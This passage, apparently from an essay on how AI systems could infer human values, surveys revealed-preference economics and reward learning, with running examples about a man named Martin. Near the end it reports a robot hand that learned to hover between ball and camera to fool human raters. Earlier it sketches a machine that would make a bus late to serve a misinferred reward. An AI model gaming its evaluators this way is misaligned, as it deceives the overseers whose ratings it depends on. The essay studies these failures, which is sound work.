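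*A Summary of Condensation* also shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result, in which a single latent contributes to all the givens. In the general case, the correspondence is between groups of latents. Each concept, together with the more general concepts above it, is a function of the matching group in the other system. Perfect condensation requires something much like redundancy, because any one of the givens that a latent contributes to must be enough to determine the latent. If we could infer happiness only by combining many weak clues, it would fail this requirement too.

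Demski lists several limitations. For some data, no condensation is close to perfect. The theory counts the effort of fetching information but ignores the effort of computing with it, and the results depend on the somewhat artificial assumption that visitors ask several questions at once. He also thinks it best to interpret the givens as questions someone is interested in. In *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), he calls the benefit "local relevance", meaning that you can answer a typical question from a small part of the information.

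That interpretation is a problem for anyone who wants to use the theorem to carry over values, because the theorem then assumes that both parties are interested in the same questions. A machine that has never had to answer whether Dana is happy doesn't need to keep any information about her happiness.

According to Demski, Eisenstat finds natural latents too objective because they suggest one universally correct way to represent the world. Demski replies that condensation, as it stands, has the same feature. A commenter on Demski's review was pessimistic about mathematical theories of alignment in general, and complained that questionable assumptions narrow their theorems in ways that are easy to misinterpret. The ghost in the attic example supports this complaint, since a guaranteed translation sounds stronger than it is. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey written to recruit mathematicians,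 more cautiously calls natural latents "a first answer".

### Whether networks and people share concepts

Concepts might agree in practice even where these theorems don't require it, and Wentworth and Lorell think they mostly do. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. Researchers have also found many features inside neural networks that people can interpret, and Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh et al. (2024) as evidence that different networks largely converge on the same internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell don't estimate how close the agreement is for any particular concept, and a network could share our concept of a tree but not our concept of dignity.

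Levine describes a 2025 theoretical result by Richens, Everitt and Abel that gives some support to the assumption that capable agents will agree in their predictions. If an agent can achieve a wide range of goals with many steps, an algorithm can extract from its behaviour the probabilities with which the environment changes from one state to another. For goals made up of n sub-goals, the bound on the error in each probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But two agents can make the same predictions with different concepts. Levine points out that the extracted model has to use some set of latent variables, and asks whose they would be.

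*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) studies the internal representations of language models, which are networks trained to predict the next word of a text. It assumes that texts come from a set of hidden concepts, that the possible next words are varied enough, and that the preceding text almost determines the value of each concept. Under these assumptions, a network's internal representation is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities, plus a constant. The network would then contain the concepts behind human writing in a fairly simple form, although each representation would mix them all. This result is a theorem rather than a measurement, and its assumptions are doubtful for the concepts that cause the most trouble when carrying values over. For example, a description of a hospital ward can easily leave open whether the staff treated a patient with dignity, so the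 text doesn't always come close to determining the value of that concept.

In an earlier experiment, *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) compared language models with people directly. People rated how moral 50 actions were and how similar each pair of actions was. The researchers got similarity scores for the same pairs from 16 models that convert text into numbers and from several versions of GPT. They then simulated learners that each used one model's scores to predict the moral ratings. The learners got 1,000 rounds of feedback on 25 of the actions and were then tested on the other 25. Learners whose model's scores matched people's more closely chose more highly rated actions and took fewer immoral ones, both during learning and in the test.

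The researchers repeated this with ten kinds of rating, including honesty and fairness, and found the same pattern for all but one. The exception was how difficult an action was, for which a closer match had no significant effect. They suspect this is because difficulty varies so much from person to person.

The experiment also gives evidence against relying on convergence. Wynn and colleagues note that many modern networks don't learn human-like representations by default. In more than 2,300 simulations with artificial values, the learner did worse the more they corrupted the similarities. Past a certain point, it would have done better to ignore the similarities altogether.

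The ratings for the ten values were averages over 20 English-speaking internet users in the United States. A network's output could match these averages well and still differ from Martin's judgment of what is fair to his nieces. Ratings of difficulty also varied between individuals.

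## What choices reveal about a person's utilities

Under the recovery premise, an observer can work out Martin's utility function from evidence about him. Economists have mostly wanted to use choices as evidence, because purchases, unlike preferences, can be observed. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a condition that purchases must meet if they come from a consistent ranking. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved exactly when a utility function fits a list of purchases.

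### Afriat's theorem

Suppose Martin spends $10 a week on bags of rice and pasta. If he buys one basket when he could have afforded another, he reveals a preference for the first. The preference is strict if he could have bought the other basket and had money left over.

Samuelson's condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, compares two baskets at a time. If Martin reveals a preference for A over B, he must never reveal a preference for B over A. The generalized axiom also covers chains of revealed preferences. If a chain leads from A to B, he must never buy B when A would have cost less. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) cites a 1958 result that the two axioms are equivalent when there are only two goods, so for rice and pasta it is enough to compare two baskets at a time.

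In the first week rice costs $1 a bag and pasta costs $2, and Martin buys 2 bags of rice and 4 of pasta. In the second week the prices are swapped. The table shows two possible purchases for that week.

| Basket | Cost at week 1 prices | Cost at week 2 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1: 2 rice, 4 pasta | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2, first version: 1 rice, 8 pasta | $17 | $10 |
| Week 2, second version: 4 rice, 2 pasta | $8 | $10 |

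The first version passes. In week 2 Martin could have bought his old basket for $8, so he strictly prefers the new one, but he couldn't have afforded the new one in week 1. The second version fails because each basket would have cost $8 in the week when he spent $10 on the other.

Afriat's theorem, in the wording of Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, is that a continuous and increasing utility function fits a set of purchases if and only if they contain no cycle of revealed preferences with a strict one in it. One way to check is to look for a utility U for each week's basket, and a positive number λ for what an extra dollar was worth to Martin that week, such that for any two weeks s and t

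U_s − U_t ≤ λ_t × (cost of basket s at week t prices − cost of basket t at week t prices).

Martin should have bought basket s in week t if it was better than basket t by more than its extra cost was worth that week. In the first version, this requires U₂ − U₁ ≤ 7λ₁ and U₁ − U₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Both hold when λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 5. In the second version, it requires U₂ − U₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and U₁ − U₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible if both λs are positive.

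One function that fits the first version is the number of bags of rice multiplied by the fourth power of the number of bags of pasta. Someone who maximises it spends a fifth of his money on rice, whatever the prices. Many other functions fit too, but they rank differently the baskets that Martin has never had to choose between. Or he may be following a rule of thumb, such as "two dollars on rice and the rest on pasta", without ranking baskets at all.

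### A score for inconsistency

The generalized axiom is a pass-or-fail test, and one careless purchase is enough to fail it. Afriat therefore proposed a score between 0 and 1, which economists call the critical cost efficiency index. For a number e in that range, Martin's purchase counts as evidence that he prefers it to another basket only if that basket would have cost at most e times what he spent. The score is the largest e at which no violations remain.

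In the failing version, each rejected basket cost 80% of what Martin spent, so his score is 0.8. The usual interpretation is that he wasted up to 20% of his budget, since he could have done as well by his own standards with less money. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, point out that he could also have made the same purchases by choosing perfectly both times if his tastes changed in between, so prices and quantities alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

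### Tests on large groups

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a test of this kind to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts, trading points in one for points in the other at a rate that changed each round. At the end, a computer picked one round and, with equal probability, one of its two accounts. Participants received 25 euro cents for every point in that account.

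The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove a typical participant's violations. Younger people and people with more income or education scored higher. Among those who managed their household's finances, people who scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, even after adjusting for income and education.

A participant can score 1 and still choose badly. Someone who puts every point in the first account, whatever the rate, is perfectly consistent, because he maximises the points in that account. But the second account is just as likely to pay out and is often cheaper. Choi and colleagues tested for this by combining each person's choices with a mirror image in which the accounts were swapped. The swap should make no difference to anyone who cares only about the money, but the average score fell to 0.733.

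In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the choices of 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain in an experiment and in the supermarket. They gave the customers 22 rounds of a similar task and analysed two years of their meat and vegetable purchases, added up by month. The average consistency scores were almost identical, at 0.941 in the task and 0.946 in the supermarket. Only 1.5% of simulated people who chose at random in the task scored above 0.9.

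But customers' scores in the task and the supermarket were not correlated. The supermarket scores were also much less impressive against a tougher benchmark, in which the researchers shuffled each person's spending shares among the different budgets. Shuffling preserves a person's spending habits but removes their response to prices. By this test, 77% of customers behaved like approximate utility maximisers in the task, but only 23% did in the supermarket.

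Scores can be much lower when the data are more detailed. Crawford and Pless analysed daily barcode records from 1,664 Danish households and found an average score of 0.508, whereas earlier studies of monthly grocery data had found 0.97 and 0.99. They attribute most of the difference to having about five times as many observations per household, which gives more chances to detect a violation. They conclude that households waste almost half of their day-to-day budget.

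There are reasons to doubt this conclusion. On a typical day a household bought only a few of its usual products, so about 98% of the prices were missing, and the researchers filled the gaps with random draws from each product's other recorded prices. Daily needs also change. Suppose Martin runs out of paper towels on Monday, when they cost $2 and soap costs $1, and out of soap on Tuesday, when the prices have swapped. He buys what he needs each day and scores 0.5, although he has wasted nothing. Crawford and Pless reply that if the scores were artefacts, they wouldn't be related to people's feelings, and they found that stressed and anxious shoppers scored higher. This suggests that the score measures something about the household, though not necessarily waste.

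Individual scores are not very stable either. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, examined eight data sets with over 1,600 participants in total, including the Dutch one. In one of their own studies, 148 people shared money with their best friend at varying exchange rates, then repeated the whole task. Lasting differences between people accounted for 43% to 52% of the variation in efficiency scores, depending on how the screen presented the choices, which was below the 75% the researchers had set as the minimum for good reliability.

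The reason seems to be that most people were highly consistent, so their scores differed little. The group's average predicted a person's next score about twice as accurately as their own last score did. The score is therefore a poor way to pick out rational individuals, but the results support the claim that people in general come close to having a utility function in such tasks. *The development gap in economic rationality of future elites* (Cappelen, Kariv and colleagues, 2023) also found that most elite students in both the United States and Africa made choices generally consistent with a utility function, though the American students scored higher.

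These experiments support the definiteness and coherence premises in a favourable setting, with two goods, visible prices and a single sitting. Participants had to pick a point on every budget line, so the task couldn't detect incomplete preferences. The generalized axiom doesn't include independence, so someone who makes the Allais choices could still satisfy it. Chen and colleagues cite work by de Clippel and others in which people whose choices fitted a utility function often used rules of thumb that mimicked one. High scores are therefore good evidence that people choose in the task as if they had a utility function, but weaker evidence that they use one to decide.

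### Betting on the weather

Suppose Martin scored 1 on every test. His choices would still leave some of his utilities open, because they depend on his beliefs too.

One ticket pays $10 if it rains tomorrow, and another pays $10 if the sun shines. Martin values them equally. The natural explanation is that he thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely and values $10 the same in either. He could also think there is only a 25% chance of rain but value the money three times as much if it rains, because he would need a taxi. The tickets would still be worth the same to him, since ¼ × 3 = ¾ × 1.

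Observing more bets on the weather won't show which of these accounts is correct. Expected utility depends on the probability of each state multiplied by the utility of the prize in that state, so an observer can halve the probability of rain and double the utility of every prize received when it rains without changing the product. Economists call utilities like those in the second account state-dependent.

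Savage's theory excludes the second account by requiring a prize to have the same value in every state. But an observer still has to decide what counts as the same prize. If he counts $10 in rain and $10 in sunshine as the same prize, he will conclude that Martin gives rain a 50% chance. If he instead counts $10 in rain and $30 in sunshine as the same prize, because both are worth 30 on the second account, he will conclude that the chance is 25% for Martin. In *State-dependent utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016) argue that Savage's small-world problem, in which an observer misjudged Martin's beliefs about fuel from his choices among cars, is another example of this difficulty.

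An economist who only wants to predict Martin's bets can ignore the difference, because both explanations predict the same bets. The problem hardly arises in the Dutch experiment, since participants knew the odds and had no reason to care which account paid out. It arises when people care about the state itself, as with illness or bad weather. The difference also matters when a machine uses its own forecast to act for Martin, as in the choice between the car and the bus pass.

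Schervish and colleagues propose a remedy that uses hypothetical acts in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state. For example, we can ask Martin to imagine that a coin toss determines both the weather and his winnings.

- In option A, heads brings rain and $10, and tails brings sunshine and nothing.
- In option B, heads brings rain and nothing, and tails brings sunshine and $10.

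The chance of rain is now stipulated to be one half, so his beliefs about the real weather no longer affect his choice. If he is indifferent, money is worth the same to him in both states. If it is worth three times as much to him in rain, he will prefer A. Schervish and colleagues prove that preferences over acts of this kind can determine a unique state-dependent utility, without assuming that any prize has a constant value. In 1983, the economists Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind had also used hypothetical preferences to address the problem.

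This seems a good solution for anyone willing to ask people about imaginary cases. But nobody can offer Martin a real coin that controls the weather, so the evidence is his judgment about an imaginary case rather than a choice. Anyone who uses revealed preference to avoid relying on what people say about themselves has to partly give up that aim.

### People Martin will never meet

Some of Martin's values concern things that none of his options affect. Let c stand for everything his choices can influence, and let h be the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai, which they can't. Suppose his utility is

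u(c) + k × h.

Nothing he does changes h, so the second term adds the same amount to every option, and he makes the same choices whatever the value of k. An observer who had recorded his whole life couldn't tell whether he wished the stranger well (k positive), didn't care (k zero) or wished her harm (k negative).

*The Pointers Problem* stresses that this is true even of an ideal reasoner with no biases. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. A strict defender of revealed preference could answer that a value that doesn't affect anyone's choices doesn't help explain them. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict what Martin will do, but not if the aim is to write a specification for a machine that could affect the stranger.

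Economists have two more practical replies. One is to give people a choice that affects the strangers. If Martin can donate to a clinic in Mumbai, what he gives is evidence of how much he cares about its patients. Extending this to people he can't help requires assuming that he values them in the same way, which is plausible, but his choices don't reveal it.

The other reply is to ask people what they value. Environmental economists face a version of this problem, because people may value a wilderness they will never visit, and nothing they buy depends on whether it survives. So the economists use surveys to ask people how much they would pay to protect it. Many economists distrust the answers, since people don't have to hand over the money, and someone who has never thought about the wilderness may make up a figure. Still, when a value doesn't affect any choice, there may be no better evidence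 than what the person says.

### The last apple

The axioms also assume that Martin's ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes a well-known counterexample from the economist Amartya Sen. Suppose Martin is at a dinner with other guests and one apple is left in the bowl. He would like it, but taking the last one would be rude, so he has nothing. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one.

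Someone who won't take the last apple chooses nothing over an apple when one is left, but an apple over nothing when two are left. His choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, although both are sensible. Someone who never takes the largest slice of cake also violates it. She chooses a small slice over a medium one, but takes the medium one when a large slice is also available.

Sen argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that the idea of consistency within choices alone is "essentially confused". Nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Martin's two choices are consistent if he is being polite, but they would conflict if he cared only about eating apples.

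A common reply is that the observer has described the options badly. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options, and Martin can rank "nothing" between them without contradiction. Redescribing the options this way makes the axiom harder to violate, as does redescribing the Allais choices in terms of regret. The observer therefore needs a reason to think that being last matters to Martin and that the colour of the bowl, for example, doesn't, and as Sen argued, that reason has to come from outside the choices.

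*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) makes the norm an explicit part of the theory. In its approach, called norm-conditional rationalizability, an observer first specifies which options a norm rules out on each menu, then asks whether the person chose the best of those that remain. At the dinner, the norm rules out the last apple, which leaves Martin only the option of taking nothing. When there are two apples, the norm rules out neither, and he takes one. A single ranking with "apple" above "nothing" therefore fits both choices, and an observer can test whether such a ranking exists by using modified versions of the revealed preference axioms.

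This is a good reply if the observer knows the norm beforehand. If he can invent norms afterwards, he can always suppose one that forbids everything except what Martin chose. The observer also needs to know why Martin follows the norm. If Martin is polite only because the other guests are watching, a machine that slipped him the last apple unseen would be helping him. If he wants the others to have a chance at it, the machine would be acting against his values, although he would have left the apple either way.

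Menus can also matter because they carry information. In an unfamiliar café, Martin chooses a sandwich over the grilled fish. If the menu had listed six other fish dishes, he would have chosen the grilled fish, because a café that sells a lot of fish probably sells it fresh. The longer menu would reverse his choice without changing his tastes. Expected utility theory can accommodate this, since the longer menu changes his beliefs about what he will get, but an observer again has to know those beliefs to infer Martin's preferences from his order.

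## How reward learning infers values, and why it struggles to separate them from mistakes

Suppose Martin sets his alarm for a morning run, then turns it off and sleeps until nine. He may prefer sleep, or he may want to run and lack the willpower. Economists' tests can show that some utility function fits his choices, but a machine that acts for him has to work from the right explanation. Reward learning algorithms are meant to estimate a reward or utility function from behaviour, comparisons or other feedback. They all need an assumed rule that connects what a person wants with what the person does.

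### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

1. The designer describes the situations Martin can be in, the actions open to him and how each action changes his situation.
2. The designer chooses a rule that says how likely Martin is to take each action, given his reward function.
3. The algorithm proposes a reward function and uses the rule to calculate how probable it makes Martin's actual behaviour.
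4. It adjusts the reward function until his behaviour is as probable as possible.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists the three rules that most algorithms use. The simplest is that the person always takes the best action. Under noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, the person usually takes good actions but sometimes makes random mistakes. Under maximal causal entropy, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable.

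Under noisy rationality, the probability that Martin takes action a in situation s is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum covers all the actions a′ open to him. Q(s, a) is the total reward he can expect if he takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The number β measures how reliable he is. If β is 0, he chooses at random, and if it is very large, he almost always takes the best action.

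Suppose that on 100 free Saturdays Martin visits his brother 73 times and goes fishing 27 times. If β is 1, the formula gives these frequencies when a visit is worth 1 more than fishing. An observer would conclude that Martin prefers visiting and that the fishing trips were mistakes, but he may like some variety, in which case none of the trips was a mistake.

The rule also implies that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. If Martin turns off his alarm every morning, the algorithm will infer that he values sleep much more than running. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that repeated mistakes like this make the inference inaccurate.

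The evidence on whether people are noisily rational is mixed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2015 study of simple economic games to support the claim that noisy rationality explains people's behaviour better on various data sets. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study that found detectable differences between data from people and data generated with the standard rules.

### Learning from comparisons

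Martin can also compare examples of behaviour instead of demonstrating it. A machine shows him two short clips and asks which he prefers. The usual rule for interpreting his answers is the Bradley-Terry model. If the rewards in the first clip add up to R₁ and those in the second to R₂, the probability that he chooses the first is

P(first) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Only the difference between the totals matters. If the totals are equal, he chooses each clip half the time. If the first clip's total is higher by 1, he chooses it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2 or 3, he chooses it 88% or 95% of the time. The algorithm adjusts its reward function until these predictions fit his choices as well as possible. Developers have used this approach to train language models such as ChatGPT, with people comparing the models' answers.

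The model assumes that one number can summarise how good each clip is. This assumption doesn't hold for someone with incomplete preferences, such as the woman who could not rank a Fabergé egg against a wedding album. She might choose the egg over the album half the time, and still do so half the time when a dollar is added to the egg. The model would then assign the dollar no value, although she would always take the egg with the dollar over the egg alone.

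*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) used comparisons to learn a reward function inside a learned world model. The method was tested on a racing game in which a car earns points for covering new parts of a track and loses points for driving onto the grass. The learning algorithm had no access to the score.

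1. The researchers recorded 600 drives and trained a world model on them. It compresses each image into a few dozen numbers, its latent variables, and predicts how these change when the car steers, accelerates or brakes.
2. A person drove inside this simulated world for about five minutes, deliberately making some unsafe moves.
3. The person then compared 500 pairs of clips from these drives, saying whether each clip was safe and, if both were, which was better. Answers based on safety got more weight in training.
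4. The system learned a reward function from the answers. It then drove in the original game by imagining many sequences of actions and choosing the one with the highest predicted reward.

The car spent significantly less time on the grass than one trained on preferences without the safety questions, but it scored fewer points than one trained with ties allowed and no safety questions. The researchers also had a second person answer the same questions. Among the pairs that neither person skipped, the two disagreed on about 2% of those with at least one unsafe clip and about 23% of the rest. A car trained on the second person's answers stayed off the grass completely and scored about as well as the first car.

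This is close to the picture of values as a function over an abstract world model, but the latent variables belonged to the machine. The car still drove well when the researchers changed the colour of either the grass or the road, but it did much worse when they changed both. Kazantzidis and colleagues think it had probably learned to associate grey with road and green with grass. The people judging the clips wanted the car to stay on the road whatever the road's colour, so the machine's function pointed to the wrong thing, as Wentworth had feared.

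The experiment shows that a machine can learn a fairly clear preference from about an hour of feedback. It doesn't test whether the Bradley-Terry model describes how people value things, because the people giving feedback followed a protocol that specified which clips to prefer.

### Assistance games

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different set-up, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment and share the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it observes the person. It can also ask questions or wait, and the person can act in ways that teach it.

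Suppose a machine is deciding whether to book Martin a weekend at his brother's. It assigns a 60% probability to the trip being worth 6 to him and a 40% probability to it being worth −10, perhaps because the brothers have just argued. Booking has an expected value of 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 10 = −0.4, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine asks first and Martin answers truthfully, it will book only when he wants to go, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. The machine defers to him because it is uncertain what he wants.

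This benefit depends on how the machine interprets Martin's answer. If he says yes to everything out of politeness, his answer contains no information and booking is still worth −0.4. A machine that believed he always answered truthfully would book the weekend anyway. So even a machine that is uncertain about the reward function needs an assumption about how Martin's behaviour relates to that function.

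### What perfect data would leave open

Suppose Martin really is noisily rational, and a machine knows his β and has watched him long enough to know exactly how often he takes each action in each situation. Even then, his reward function would be only partially identifiable, meaning that the data would rule out some candidates but leave more than one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that two kinds of change to the reward function would make no difference to Martin's behaviour.

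The first is potential shaping, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from situation s to s′, where Φ can be any function from situations to numbers and γ is the discount factor. The marathon runner's combined rewards and penalties for changes in her speed are an example.

The second change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose Martin's bus to his brother's house is late half the time. The trip is worth 6 to him if the bus is on time and 4 if it is late, for an average of 5. If an on-time trip were worth 0 and a late one 10, the average would still be 5, and he would take the bus just as often.

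Neither change affects how policies rank, as long as the environment stays the same. But a machine might be able to change the environment, for example by making the bus punctual 90% of the time. The trip would then be worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8 on the correct account but only 1 on the other, and the machine would serve Martin's supposed values better by making the bus late.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action's probabilities of leading to each result have changed, then for any number, some reward function fits all of Martin's earlier behaviour and gives the action that number as its new expected reward. The theorem assumes that rewards can depend on what an action leads to, as in the bus example.

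Observing people in several environments partly solves this problem. If the bus company improves its timetable and Martin starts visiting more often, the machine can conclude that he likes punctual buses.

They also found that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. If Martin always chose the better clip, his answers would show only how the clips rank. If he makes mistakes exactly as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the frequency of his mistakes shows how much better one clip is than another. But this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If Martin chose one clip 73% of the time because his mood varied, the machine would still infer a difference of 1.

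### Planners and rewards

So far the machine has known the rule that connects Martin's rewards with his behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens if it has to learn this rule too. They call the rule a planner, which is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner contains all of Martin's rationality and all of his biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with his policy π if

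p(R) = π.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof is short, because one can choose a planner that returns π whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

Here are three pairs that fit everything Martin does.

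| Planner | Reward function | What a machine would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever Martin does, 0 for anything else | He already does exactly what he wants |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever Martin does, 0 for anything else | Anything else would be better for him |
| Rule-follower: does what π says, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | He doesn't care what happens |

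Under the first reward function, Martin wants to set his alarm and also wants to turn it off. This reward function is like the one Shah used to show that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Under the second explanation, Martin hates doing both, but does them because he always picks the worst option. Under the third, he does both automatically and has no preference about either.

Most people would offer a fourth explanation, that Martin wants to be fit but gives in to comfort in the morning. This explanation also has a mirror image, in which he wants to be unfit and plans in exactly the opposite way.

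Watching Martin in more environments doesn't help, because every pair predicts the same behavior in every situation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, points out that the choice between pairs therefore doesn't matter for predicting him. But a machine acting for him would do opposite things under the first two pairs in the table.

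Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result about how bad this could be. A policy's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy. Whatever the machine does, some reward function compatible with Martin's behaviour would make its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They argue that choosing the simplest pair would not lead a machine to the right one.

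1. Take any pair that fits Martin's behaviour. A program that contains the pair can produce his policy by applying the planner to the reward function.
2. So describing his policy takes hardly any more code than describing the pair.
3. Given the policy, a few more lines are enough to build any of the three pairs in the table.
4. So each of these three pairs is almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
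5. The sensible pair has to specify what Martin's biases are and how strong they are, and his policy doesn't contain this information.
6. So the sensible pair is probably more complex than the three in the table.

The mirror image of the sensible pair is also almost exactly as simple as the original, because it needs only two extra minus signs.

Steps 1 to 4 are a proof, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is written as a single character, but they would have to know the right answer already. Step 5 is an informal argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann call the conclusion a conjecture.

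A full account of someone's planner would have to include the details of their biases. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. Psychologists who asked people what was rational in the Allais choices got different answers, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument. To decide whether someone who takes the guaranteed million has made a mistake or is reasonably avoiding regret, we need a view about what matters to that person.

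Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" that it cannot learn from observation alone. They connect this to David Hume's claim that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational. These judgments often agree, so people must share such assumptions.

This seems right, and it makes the theorem less discouraging than it first appears. A weak assumption, such as that people are better than chance at getting what they want, would rule out an anti-rational Martin. With that assumption alone, the machine still could not infer whether he should have got up for his run. Asking him would help, but the machine would need a further assumption about when his answers are reliable. If he says at night that he wants to run and at seven in the morning that he wants to sleep, one of the answers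 may be a mistake, and the machine could not work out which from the answers alone.

### When the assumed rule is slightly wrong

Designers could accept all this and choose a reasonable rule, such as noisy rationality. Any rule will be at least slightly "misspecified", meaning it differs from how Martin actually behaves, so it matters how much harm a small inaccuracy does.

In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate give a condition for when a misspecified rule is harmless. Suppose the machine assumes that Martin follows rule f, but he actually follows rule g. The machine will still rank policies correctly if Martin always behaves as f would predict for some reward function that ranks policies in the same order as his own. For example, the machine can be wrong about how noisy he is. If it assumes that β is 1 when it is really 2, it will infer rewards twice as large as his real ones, but this doesn't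 change which policies are better.

Being wrong about how much Martin discounts the future is more harmful. Suppose he is indifferent between a fishing trip today and a visit to his brother in ten days. If he multiplies the value of future events by 0.9 for each day of delay, a visit is worth 1/0.9¹⁰, or about 2.9, fishing trips. A machine that assumes a factor of 0.95 will calculate that it is worth only about 1.7. If the machine had to choose for him between a visit today and something as good as two fishing trips, it would reject the visit, although Martin would prefer it.

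Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how large such errors can get. They use a measure of distance between reward functions that is zero if and only if the two functions rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

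This is a mathematical result about what can happen, and real errors might be smaller. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also reports that an experimental study by Chan and colleagues found large errors when the assumed rule was wrong. The errors shrank as the rule became more accurate, so building better models of how people go wrong seems worthwhile.

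### Modelling ignorance and bias

Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman developed algorithms that infer a person's preferences and biases together. One bias they included is hyperbolic discounting. Suppose Martin divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + t. A lie-in is worth 4 to him straight away. A run is worth 7, but he feels the benefit a day later.

When the alarm goes off, the lie-in is worth 4 and the run is worth 7/2 = 3.5, so he stays in bed. A day earlier, the lie-in was worth 4/2 = 2 and the run was worth 7/3, or about 2.3, so he set the alarm. If he instead multiplied values by the same factor for each day of delay, the extra day would shrink both values by the same proportion and he would never change his mind.

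If we model Martin as noisily rational with this kind of constant discounting, we have to treat either setting the alarm or turning it off as a random error, even if he does both every day. A hyperbolic model explains both actions and implies that he values the run more than the lie-in. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research suggesting that people are better modelled as hyperbolic discounters.

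That research supports hyperbolic discounting as a description of how people choose, but it doesn't show that Martin's impatience is a mistake. A designer who puts the discounting in the planner has decided that a machine should help Martin go running. Another designer could put it in the reward function, and the machine would then let him sleep.

False beliefs cause similar problems. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* gives the example of Ben, who takes a tin of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the tin contains tuna. An algorithm that models his beliefs as well as his desires can use other evidence to decide between these explanations. If there is already evidence that he hates anchovies, the algorithm can infer that he probably took the wrong tin.

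Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to have a machine learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them by hand. They considered two assumptions that could make this possible. One is that people are close to noisily rational, so the machine can start with a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit their behavior. The other is that the machine can learn how people plan from tasks where their rewards are known, then use this to infer their rewards in other tasks. According to Skalse and Abate, the study concluded that learning the planner and the rewards in separate steps poses significant practical challenges. The second approach also assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both sets of tasks, and someone has to specify the rewards in the first set.

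### What the evaluator believes

People who compare clips can misjudge what they see. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to learn to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought it had grasped the ball when it was only between the ball and the camera. They gave it good ratings for this, so it learned to put itself there instead of grasping the ball.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the rating to what the evaluator believes happened. They assume that a person thinks in terms of features, such as "the ball was grasped", and gives each feature ω a value R(ω). If λ(ω) is the extent to which the feature is really present and ε(ω) is the extent to which the evaluator believes it is, then

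true value = Σ λ(ω) R(ω), and rating = Σ ε(ω) R(ω).

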